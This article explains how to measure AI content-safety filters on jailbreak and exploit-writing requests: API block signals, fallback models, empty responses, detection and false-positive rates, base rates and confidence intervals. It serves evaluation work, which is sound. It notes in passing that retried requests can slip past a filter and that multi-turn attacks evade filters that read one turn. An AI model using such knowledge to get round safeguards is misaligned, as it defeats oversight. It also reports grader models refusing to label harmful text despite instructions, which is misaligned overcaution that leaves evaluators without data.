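# Measuring content-safety filters on jailbreak and exploit-writing tasks: detection, false positives and empty responses

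## What a safety filter does and how one test can end

A content-safety filter is a program that runs alongside a large language model and checks what users ask, what the model answers, or both. When the filter flags a text as harmful, the surrounding system may withhold the answer. Companies that sell access to language models use these filters because training does not always stop a model from giving harmful answers. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and a separate filter catches some of what the training misses.

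To measure a filter, a tester sends it harmful requests and counts how many it stops, then sends harmless ones and counts how many it stops by mistake. But "stops" is ambiguous, because one request can end in at least eight ways. In several of them the tester receives no text, and can't tell why unless the test software recorded more than the text.

### Where the filter sits

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as layers: training that makes the model decline dangerous requests, a filter made up of classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch the interaction), and later analysis of misuse patterns.

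Training a model to refuse changes the model itself, and the same network writes either the refusal or the exploit (code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what it should not). A filter is a separate program that classifies content independently of the model. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and a filter that blocks a response gives the model no feedback. A tester therefore learns little about the model from a block, because the model may have written a complete exploit that the filter removed, or it may have been about to decline.

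An input filter reads the request, which includes more than the latest message, before the model starts. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results. Content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

An output filter checks the model's answer. Chat products usually stream the answer, sending it in pieces as the model generates it, so the filter has to classify unfinished text and may trigger after the user has read half the answer. Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI models keeps sending segments until it detects content in a blocked category, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. OpenAI sometimes delays the stream while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, no text appears.

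*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests an exchange classifier, a filter that first assesses the prompt alone and then judges the answer together with the prompt. Reading both helps because a block of code can look ordinary without the question that produced it. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate input and output filters because a larger model now read the outputs.

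A filter normally reaches its verdict by comparing a score with a threshold. Google lets developers choose how probable harm must be before the filter blocks, according to its *Safety settings*. The score reflects probability rather than severity, so "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though the second is arguably worse. These adjustable filters are off by default on current Gemini models, but nobody can disable the built-in protections, which cover cyberattacks among other things, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. A tester who keeps the default settings therefore measures only the built-in protections. Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, which it calls a safety margin. The same setting can therefore produce both a high block rate and a high rate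 of mistaken blocks.

### One request, eight endings

Suppose a tester asks for working code that exploits a known memory flaw in a web server. The tester sends the request through the provider's API, the interface that programs use instead of the chat window. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the API returns in enough detail to trace the request, and lists exploit development as a reason for blocking.

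The filter may flag the request but let it through. Google offers this as a setting, BLOCK_NONE, which returns the harm scores and blocks nothing, so that developers can apply their own rules. A similar setting, OFF, returns no scores. Anthropic's interface fills in its field for refusal details only when a refusal occurs, so a flag without a block would not appear there.

The filter can also stop the request before the model has produced anything, which is a hard block. Anthropic then returns HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, with an empty content list, zero output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) and the stop reason "refusal". Another field normally names the policy area, here "cyber", but it can be null, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value. The term "refusal" is misleading because it refers here to a classifier's block. The model has declined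 nothing and may never have seen the request.

Other providers signal the same event differently. Microsoft returns HTTP 400, the code for a rejected request, when the filter blocks a prompt, but a success code with the finish reason "content_filter" when it blocks an answer. Google's newer Interactions API returns HTTP 400 in both cases, and its error code "safety" can refer to either the input or the response, so a tester cannot tell from the code which of the two filters fired. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists the error code "cyber_policy". In OpenAI's apps, the user may see only a fixed notice, such as "This content can't be shown". Such a notice is weak evidence about the request. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of an additional check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

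A filter can also block a response midway, after the tester has already received the first lines of the exploit. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows an example in which a little text is followed by the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output, which is sensible for an app. A tester who wants to know what harm got through should keep it, since it may contain the harmful part. The evidence also depends on whether the response is streamed. Without streaming, Microsoft's service normally returns none of a filtered answer and only rarely returns part of it.

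Under fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's apps do this by default and show a notice with the name of the model that answered; API customers have to switch it on. The API response looks like any other success, except that its model field names the substitute and a marker in the content shows the handoff. For about an hour afterward, the API may send later turns in the conversation straight to the substitute. No model has declined those turns, so they have no marker, and only the model field and the usage record show which model answered. Anthropic's documentation includes a field in the marker for the policy area behind the handoff, but *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software, Inspect, says that the API does not report the area when a fallback serves the request. A tester who needs the policy area should check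 the raw responses.

OpenAI has also used fallback. Its *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, an early-2026 coding model, to the weaker GPT-5.2, with the responding model visible in the request logs. Providers choose whether users can see this. Anthropic at first shipped one safeguard, on help with developing frontier language models, that acted without telling the user, and later told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell which model they were getting.

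If the filter lets the request pass, the model may still decline in words, which is called a model refusal. The API returns it as an ordinary answer with an ordinary stop reason. *UniSAFE* (2026) and *Harm or Humor* (2026), two benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, make a similar distinction between model-level refusals and system-level blocks. *UniSAFE* detects model refusals by searching the first 20 characters of an output for phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". This works only when the opening shows whether the model refused. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, does not accept refusal wording as proof of a safe answer, because a response can open with a disclaimer and then reveal the technical content.

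The model may also return an empty response without being blocked. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty responses of two or three tokens with the normal stop reason "end_turn", typically after the model receives tool results. Exploit tasks involve many tool results, so this ending is not unusual there. Empty responses also have other causes.

The remaining answers contain text and are either useless or harmful. A useless answer might explain memory flaws in general or supply code that does not run, while a harmful one gives the tester a working exploit or a good part of one. The grader, which is the person, rule or model that rates answers, has to judge which kind each answer is. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used a model that compared each answer with a list of topics a full answer would contain, required a minimum number of them, and checked for technical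 depth and concrete steps. Exploits can be checked more directly by running the code.

### What a log keeps

The table lists the eight ways a test can end, what Anthropic's API returns for each, and what remains if the test software stores only the text.

| Ending | Signal from Anthropic's API | Text in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged but answered | Nothing that marks a flag | An answer |
| Hard block before output | Stop reason "refusal", empty content | None |
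| Cut off midway | Stop reason "refusal" after some text | A fragment |
| Fallback | Model field names another model | An answer |
| Model refusal | Normal stop reason | A refusal in words |
| Empty without explanation | "end_turn", two or three tokens | None |
| Useless answer | Normal stop reason | An answer |
| Harmful answer | Normal stop reason | An answer |

The last column alone doesn't show whether a filter worked or the model returned nothing for some other reason. It also doesn't show whether an answer came from the tested model or a substitute. The same block can make a model look safe in a safety test, where an empty string looks like a success, and incompetent in a test of exploit writing, where it looks like a failure. UK AISI notes that a run ending in an unhandled refusal typically scores zero, which is indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task.

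Error monitoring does not catch a block returned with status 200, because that status does not signal an error. In Anthropic's batch mode, where a customer submits many requests at once, blocked requests are even marked "succeeded". Test software can also obscure a block. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) records a case in which the program running the model reported a refusal as an empty response and sent the request again. Retrying can change the result, because some filters block a text on one attempt and allow it on another. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that the filter of the Chinese provider Moonshot let a prompt through twice, then blocked ten identical requests in a row. Software that retries until it gets a response will therefore make a filter look weaker than it is for a user who asks once.

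An easy remedy is to save the status code, stop reason and model field with the text. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts a block by Microsoft's filter as a refusal but marks it separately, so anyone can later tell filter blocks from other refusals. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, lists filter blocks and transport failures in separate columns. In its results, the model Kimi K3 lost 157 of 600 attempts to transport failures and none to a filter. Even good records can leave the source of a blank response unclear. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, logged blank turns with a success status and a content-filter flag. They came back in a median of 2.7 seconds, against a comparison figure of 16.8 seconds reported for the same model. The flag and the short response times point to a filter, but the requests had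 passed through an intermediate server, and the testers could not tell whether that server or the provider had done the filtering.

### Model, filter and grader

The filter can also fail to give a verdict. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the answer arrives with status 200. Only an error message in the filter results shows that the filter did not check the content. A tester who misses that message will record a harmful request as "not flagged" even though it was never checked.

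Graders also sometimes return no label, because many are language models with their own safeguards and the job requires reading harmful text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to sort answers into complied, refused and deflected. Although its instructions stated that declining to label an answer prevents no harm because the text already exists, it declined some. The older Claude Opus 4.8 was then tried on those, and people labelled whatever remained by hand. A missing label doesn't mean that an answer is safe. Graders may well decline the most explicit answers most often, in which case dropping unlabelled answers would hide the worst of what got through.

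### Two kinds of test material

A red-team dialogue is a conversation, often of many turns, in which a tester plays an attacker and tries to obtain harmful content. Microsoft describes prompt attacks as ranging from intricate role-play to subtle subversion of the safety objective. These dialogues are hard to filter because the attacker's aim can be spread over ten messages, none of which looks harmful alone, so a filter that reads only the latest message has little evidence of it.

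Earlier turns in a dialogue can also affect later results, which makes detections harder to count. After a block, Anthropic requires the developer to remove or rephrase the offending turn and warns that continuing without doing so brings further refusals, so one detection can show up as five blocked turns. After a fallback, the remaining turns may test the substitute model. At OpenAI, a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access after enough suspicious traffic, under the same error code that a single suspicious request can produce. Late items in a long red-team session may then fail because of what the tester sent an hour earlier.

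An exploit-writing task gives the model a piece of flawed software, or a description of the flaw, and asks for code that takes advantage of it. The topic is easy to detect, but harmful requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Such requests are called dual-use. OpenAI counts penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis among the defensive work that could also enable harm. Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful, and its filter for Fable 5 blocks both.

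Many exploit tasks also run the model as an agent that reads files, executes commands and tries again over dozens of calls. The filter can fire on any of these calls, in response to source code or command output as well as the tester's own text. The agent's earlier actions may matter more than its final message. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of office agents, counts a provider's block as a successful stop only if the harm has not already occurred. Tests of exploit agents need the same caution, because a block on the twentieth call does not undo an exploit the agent ran on the twelfth.

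## Detection, hard blocks, false positives and true misses: definitions and formulas

A tester can calculate four rates from a log of how each request ended: how often the filter flags harmful requests, how often it withholds the answer, how often it flags or blocks harmless requests, and how often it misses a request that the model then answers harmfully. Each rate is a fraction, but papers differ in what they count and what they divide by.

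### The four rates

| Rate | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Harmful items that the filter flags | All harmful items |
| Hard-block rate | Harmful items on which the filter withholds the answer | All harmful items |
| False-positive rate | Benign items that the filter flags or blocks (state which) | All benign items |
| True-miss rate | Harmful items that the filter does not flag and the model answers harmfully | All harmful items |

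Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the filter flags 150. It withholds the answer to 130 and sends the other 20 to a weaker model, which writes harmful content for 2 and harmless general advice for 18. Of the 50 requests that the filter misses, the main model declines 30 in words, answers 5 uselessly and gives harmful answers to 15. The tester also sends 1,000 benign requests, and the filter flags 10.

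The detection rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%, the hard-block rate is 65% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The 50 harmful requests that the filter did not flag are raw misses. The raw-miss rate, here 25%, is always one minus the detection rate. Only 15 of the 50 are true misses, which gives a true-miss rate of 7.5%. (Every run in this example has a known ending; unexplained empty responses need a counting rule of their own.) The two kinds of miss are related as follows:

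true-miss rate = (1 − detection rate) × share of missed items that the model answers harmfully

In the example, that is 25% × 30%.

The attack success rate usually describes the whole system. It is the share of harmful requests for which the user receives harmful content, whatever the filter did. Here it is 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, because the weaker model's two harmful answers also count. The gap between this figure and the true-miss rate grows if a filter flags without blocking, or cuts off an answer too late.

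Refusal rates are harder to compare across papers because they depend on whether filter blocks count as refusals. The rate for this test is 80% if they do (130 blocks plus 30 refusals by the main model) and 15% if only the main model's refusals count.

Detection rate is also called recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 150 out of 160 in the example. "ASR" normally stands for attack success rate, where a low number is good. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) instead uses it for "Attack Safety Rate", its equivalent of the detection rate, where a high number is good, and calls the false-positive rate the "Overblocking Rate".

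### Why raw misses overstate harm

One minus the detection rate overstates the share of attacks that cause harm, because the model refuses or botches many of the requests that the filter lets through. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured both quantities with nine jailbreak methods and a series of filters in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With no filter, an average of 23.7% of attacks produced a harmful answer. Llama Guard, a filter built on a language model, let 70.4% of attacks through when applied to the requests, about three times the 22.7% that ended in a harmful answer.

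This filter flagged about 30% of the attacks but lowered the harm by only one percentage point, presumably because the model would have refused most of the flagged requests anyway.

The share of raw misses that are true misses varies too much to estimate one from the other with a fixed ratio. Llama Guard missed 95.2% of a set of harmful requests in Bengali, but only 4.4% of the set led to harmful answers. It also missed every attack from X-Teaming, a method in which cooperating AI agents steer a conversation over many turns, and 91% of those attacks succeeded. Raw misses can also exaggerate the differences between filters. One version of the SelfDefend filter missed 42.5% of attacks and Meta's Prompt Guard missed 59.7%, but the attack success rates were 16.0% and 16.3%.

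For output filters, Wang and colleagues count only the harmful responses that the filter lets through, so harmless answers don't inflate the pass rate as they do for input filters. Because of this difference in counting, Llama Guard's pass rate falls from 70.4% to 22.5% when it checks answers instead of requests, even though attack success barely changes, from 22.7% to 22.5%.

True misses are closer to what a tester wants to know, but the count depends on the grader. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight grading methods on one dataset and finds substantial disagreement between them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a small manual audit of 40 answers that the grader of HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, had marked as harmful. Only 3 met a stricter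 test of whether someone could act on them. A report of a true-miss rate should therefore name the grader and state its threshold for harm.

### Operating points and matched comparison

A filter that works by scoring requests has no single detection rate. Lowering its threshold makes it flag more harmful requests and also more benign ones, so each threshold fixes a pair of rates, which researchers call an operating point. Developers often choose the threshold from the benign side. They collect benign requests, decide what share α they are willing to flag, and set:

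threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores

With 1,000 benign requests and α at 1%, the threshold is the score that ten of them exceed.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. One rule that Aswal and Hudelot tested detected 92.8% of jailbreak prompts, but it also flagged 91.2% of safe prompts, so it flagged nearly everything. On the same test, a small version of Llama Guard detected 39.2% of jailbreak prompts and flagged no safe ones. Most people would rather deploy the Llama Guard model, even though its detection rate is much lower.

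Many papers report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection against false positives at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. One of them, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks that add a string of characters to the request, yet it caught only 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Two teams could test this same detector at those two settings and conclude that one had built a far better filter.

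Two filters can swap rank when the false-positive target changes. On the Llama 3 model with a 5% target, MTK detected an average of 74.2% of attacks, compared with 68.3% for a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With a 1% target, MTK fell to 17.4% and the simple classifier to 41.6%, which was the best average of any internal detector at that target.

To compare two filters fairly, the tester first runs both on the same benign requests and sets each filter's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. The tester then keeps the thresholds fixed and measures detection on a shared set of harmful requests. The thresholds should be checked on a separate set of benign requests.

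Outsiders often can't change a commercial filter's threshold, but a tester can adjust the other filter to match the commercial filter's false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) did this in *Gate AI*, a vendor's preprint on its own detector, by retuning their threshold to each competitor's published rate. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the same data they then scored slightly inflates their detector's results. For competitors that had published no false-positive rate, they assumed 1%, so those comparisons are not truly matched.

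### Which benign requests?

A false-positive rate also depends on the benign prompts used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of harmless requests that sound harmful, while no filter flagged more than 8.3% of ordinary instructions.

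Testers need two kinds of benign material. A sample of real traffic shows how often users will run into the filter. A matched benign set pairs each harmful item with a harmless one of similar topic, length, format and number of turns, to show whether the filter responds to harm or only to the subject. If the harmful items ask for exploits and the benign ones ask for recipes, a filter that flags every mention of software flaws will get a perfect score. Length can mislead in the same way, so Goehausen and Sousa treat a correlation above 0.3 between a prompt's length and its score as a warning sign. Matching is difficult in security work because people disagree about which requests are benign.

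### When harmful requests are rare

Detection and false-positive rates each look at one kind of request, so they don't depend on how common harmful requests are. Precision does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula, with π for the share of requests that are harmful:

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

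Take a filter that detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. The table applies the formula to one million requests.

| Harmful requests | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 50 | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The filter is the same in every row. Almost every flag is correct on a balanced test set, but more than 99% of flags are false if only one request in 10,000 is harmful. Ignoring how rare harmful requests are is the base-rate fallacy. With one harmful request in 10,000, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to only about 9%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct. Because benign prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in practice, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at false-positive rates as low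 as 0.1%.

Test sets rarely reflect how uncommon attacks are in real use. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of difficult harmless sessions moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

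*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, gives a more extreme example. One monitor caught 86% of the bad runs but also flagged 78% of the good ones. With 8.1% of runs bad, its precision was 8.9%, so a flagged run was barely more likely to be bad than a run picked at random. Another monitor, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, had a precision of about 60%.

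The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, has the same weakness. Goehausen and Sousa calculate that flagging every item in their test collection would give an F1 of 84.44%, because most of the items are attacks.

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. If people review every flag, they must read about 10,000 to find 95 harmful requests, which may be unworkable. If the filter blocks flagged requests automatically, 1% of harmless requests fail, which a company may accept if the harm it wants to prevent is severe enough.

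### Turns, dialogues, tasks and sessions

All of these rates need a unit to count, which can be a turn (one message and its answer), a whole dialogue, a task such as writing one exploit, or a session (everything a user does in one sitting).

If a tester spreads an attack over ten turns and the filter flags only the ninth, the detection rate is 10% when counted by turn and 100% when counted by dialogue. For most purposes the dialogue is the better unit, since the attacker wants one result from it. Similarly, *Cortex* (2026) treats an attack that adapts over several passes as a single trial with a fixed budget.

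Timing matters in dialogues as it does with exploit agents: if the model gave the harmful content on the seventh turn, the flag on the ninth came too late. A tester should therefore record the turn of the first flag and the turn on which harmful content first reached the user, and report:

timely detection rate = harmful dialogues that the filter flags before harmful content reaches the user / all harmful dialogues

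An output filter acts in time if it withholds the seventh answer, but not if it flags the answer after delivery. Detectors that run only after a session has ended also act too late. Abbasi and colleagues state that their recall counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not harmful actions prevented.

Longer dialogues also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If it flags each benign request with probability f, and the requests are independent, then:

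chance of at least one false positive in n requests = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a block rate of 0.5% per request, the chance of at least one block in 200 independent requests is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per request would have to be about 0.005%. Real requests are not independent, because someone who analyses malware all day will trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone who writes letters may never do so. At the same average rate, the blocks therefore fall on fewer sessions than they would if requests were independent.

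Detection and false-positive rates should use the same unit, because mixing units can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter detects 95% of harmful dialogues and flags 0.5% of benign turns. The filter has many chances to catch each harmful dialogue, but the per-turn false-positive rate doesn't show how many benign dialogues would be flagged at least once over the same number of chances. Similarly, a filter that splits a long prompt into chunks and uses the highest chunk score, as Goehausen and Sousa's does, gives longer prompts more chances to cross the threshold.

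### Confidence intervals

The test with 15 true misses in 200 requests gave a rate of 7.5%, but another 200 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. The Wilson interval suits filter tests because, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) explains, it remains valid near 0% and 100%, where the usual approximation fails. *AgentCIScope* (2026) writes out the formula. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

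(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 out of 200, this gives a range from 4.6% to 12.0%.

A filter with no misses in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. Zero misses in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact formula to harmful outputs and finds that zero in 520 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 with 0.14%. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the 520-prompt benchmark AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

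The Wilson interval gives a somewhat higher upper limit than the rule of three. *NetInjectBench* (2026) reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios and a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%; the rule of three would give 1.25%. The rule of three puts the full 5% error allowance on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between both sides. Either is acceptable if testers say which one they used.

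### Variants of one request

These formulas assume independent trials, and red-team sets often violate that assumption. Testers commonly write a few harmful requests and make many versions of each by translating it, rewording it or wrapping it in different jailbreaks. If the filter catches one version, it will probably catch others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

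One example is the attack family that MTK mostly missed at one threshold and fully caught at a slightly higher one. Its 500 prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the added characters. On another model, Mistral, detection of this family ranged from 0% to 100% when Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the reference examples that MTK compares prompts with. Prompts that pass or fail together like this provide far less evidence than 500 independent observations. The researchers then applied the same attack to 850 different requests, and MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama 2. This suggests that prompts that share a jailbreak can behave alike even when their requests differ.

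*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction, which it credits to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of versions per request, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. For example, ten requests with 30 versions each make 300 prompts. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. With zero misses, the true miss rate could then be as high as about 15%, compared with the 1% limit that the rule of three gives for 300 independent prompts.

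ρ can't be estimated from a test with no misses, because all of the results are the same. *Cortex* warns that identical results produce an interval of zero width, which is not evidence of certainty. It is more cautious to count only the base requests. Zero misses in ten base requests is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

When the results do vary, the tester can estimate the effect directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for results in the same group that deviate from the average together. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. On a maths benchmark that translates each question into several languages, the ratio was 1.88. The method needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. The tester can also draw repeated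 random samples of whole groups and measure how much the rate varies between samples. *PACE* (2026), which tests access controls for AI agents, resamples complete agent runs, and whole tasks where several attacks share a task.

Repeating a prompt creates the same problem. *The Great Pretender* runs 1,000 prompts five times each and enters 5,000 trials into the Wilson formula, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Miller advises averaging the repeats for each prompt, then calculating the error across prompts. Repeats reduce the noise in each prompt's result, but they don't replace new prompts.

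When two filters are tested on the same items, comparing their results item by item is more sensitive than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because the same items tend to be easy or hard for both. The tester should calculate the difference on each item, then the uncertainty of the average difference. For yes-or-no results, McNemar's test does this using only the items on which the filters disagree. Suppose two filters each detect about 80% of 500 independent requests and disagree on 30, with one right on 25 of those and the other on 5. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, even though the detection rates are only four points apart.

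## How empty responses change the rates

An empty response is a run that returns no usable text, whatever the cause. Calculating the four rates requires a known outcome for every run, so the tester has to count each empty response as a catch or a miss, or exclude it. If a quarter of the runs are empty, this choice can change a filter's detection rate by 25 points. The error can be even larger if the test software also records the filter's own blocks as unexplained blanks.

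### Six causes and how to tell them apart

The raw API response usually identifies the cause, if the tester saved it.

| Cause | What the log shows | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider block | A stop reason such as "refusal", "content_filter" or "SAFETY", or an HTTP 400 error that mentions filtering | Send the request again unchanged; a block usually recurs |
| Reasoning used up the token limit | "max_tokens", "length" or "incomplete", with output tokens at the limit | Rerun with a higher limit |
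| Timeout or overload | An HTTP 429 or 5xx error, or no stop reason | Send the same request later |
| Turn with only a tool call | "tool_use" and a tool call in the content | Run the tool and continue |
| Parsing error | Content in the raw response but none in the results file, or a "malformed" stop reason | Parse the saved response again |
| Truly empty output | A normal stop reason and very few tokens | Correct the message order, then ask the model to continue |

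Providers use different names for blocks. Google Cloud's stop reasons include SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST, along with OTHER, which leaves the cause open. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* has separate values for "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered". The name can also depend on how the tester connects. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the response of software, games and other environments to an action. Their test software used a format compatible with OpenAI's, so Anthropic's blocks arrived as "content_filter" rather than Anthropic's own "refusal". A search for blank answers would have missed 24 of the 3,696 blocks they counted, because those 24 came with partial text.

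Some signals are ambiguous. Microsoft returns HTTP 400 for a filtered prompt, but Anthropic can return it for a badly formed request, such as a follow-up that omits a tool's result. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, a blocked turn can have the normal stop reason "end_turn". Anthropic tells developers to check both the stop reason and the stop details for "refusal", because either field may lack it.

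Token limits cause empty responses because many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts toward the limit. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If a model reaches the limit before it writes any visible text, the API normally returns the status "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens", and the usage record gives the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. *BioDisclose* capped outputs at 2,048 tokens and sorted every request into a normal answer, a model refusal or a provider block, which leaves no category for a run that uses all its tokens on reasoning. Models can exhaust even a generous limit. Saban and colleagues had 90 runs that returned no answer for reasons other than a block, and in 86 of them the model had used all 65,536 tokens.

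The status field is sometimes wrong. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, describes a GPT-5 response that was cut short at 200 tokens, yet the API marked it complete and gave no details. Comparing the number of output tokens with the limit as well is safer. Another post, *Responses API*, from February 2026, describes another pattern to look for, in which the output contains reasoning items but no message and the token count is above zero.

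Timeouts and overloads normally produce an HTTP error, but test software loses the record of it if it catches the error and stores an empty string. When Anthropic streams an answer, the stop reason arrives only near the end, so a dropped connection can leave the answer without one. In Anthropic's software kit for agents, a missing stop reason means that no API response arrived, for example because of an earlier error. Heavy traffic may also raise the hard-block rate, because Anthropic returns the original refusal when the fallback model is too busy.

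A turn that contains only a tool call looks blank only to a tester who reads just the text. Anthropic's sample code for reading a response returns an empty string when it finds no text block, which suits an app but hides why the text is missing in a test. In an exploit task, the model can put the exploit in a command or a file and write nothing to the user, so the grader should also read the tool calls.

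Parsing errors occur when the answer exists but the test software cannot read it. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, recorded six blanks from one Gemma model. Two were empty responses, and four were requests that failed because the expected answer field was missing.

Anthropic traces many truly empty outputs to how developers build the conversation. If they add text directly after a tool's result, the model follows the pattern and ends its turn early. Sending the empty response back unchanged doesn't help.

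According to the logs from one run of *The LALA Benchmark*, content filtering caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures, but nobody could establish why the same model gave six empty responses in an earlier run.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester sends 200 harmful requests. The filter flags 120 and withholds the answers to 100 of those. Of the 80 it doesn't flag, 50 get empty responses with no recorded cause. Of the other 30, the model declines 12 in words, answers 10 harmfully and gives useless answers to 8.

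| Treatment of runs without text | Detection rate | Observed true-miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 50 empties as unflagged | 120/200 = 60% | 10/200 = 5% |
| Drop the 50 empties | 120/150 = 80% | 10/150 = 6.7% |
| Count the 50 empties as catches | 170/200 = 85% | 10/200 = 5% |
| Log the 100 hard blocks as empties too, and drop all 150 | 20/50 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |

The last row comes from a log that keeps only the response text. Dropping every blank run removes the filter's 100 hard blocks as well as the 50 unexplained empty responses. The filter flagged 20 of the 50 runs that remain. A stricter filter would score even lower under this rule. If it had also withheld those 20 answers, detection would be 0% because no flagged run would remain.

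The 5% true-miss rate counts empty responses as harmless, since the user received nothing harmful from them in this test. But a user who gets a blank can try again, and if the cause was a timeout, the next attempt may produce the exploit. In the worst case, all 50 empty runs would have produced harmful answers that the filter didn't flag, and the true-miss rate would be 60 out of 200, or 30%. A third of the 30 unflagged runs with text were harmful, and if the same share holds for the empty runs, a middle estimate is about 13%.

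An empty run could have been a catch or a true miss, but not both. The pessimistic reading counts every empty run as a true miss, which gives 60% detection and 30% true misses. The optimistic reading counts them all as catches, which gives 85% and 5%. A report that pairs 60% detection with 5% true misses describes the logged runs, not what would happen if users tried again.

### When to drop an empty run

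A tester can drop an empty run if the filter had nothing to check. For an output filter, this happens when the model uses up its token limit before writing anything, or when the connection fails before the model produces an answer. But if the run is empty because the filter withheld the answer, the tester has to keep the run and count it as a catch.

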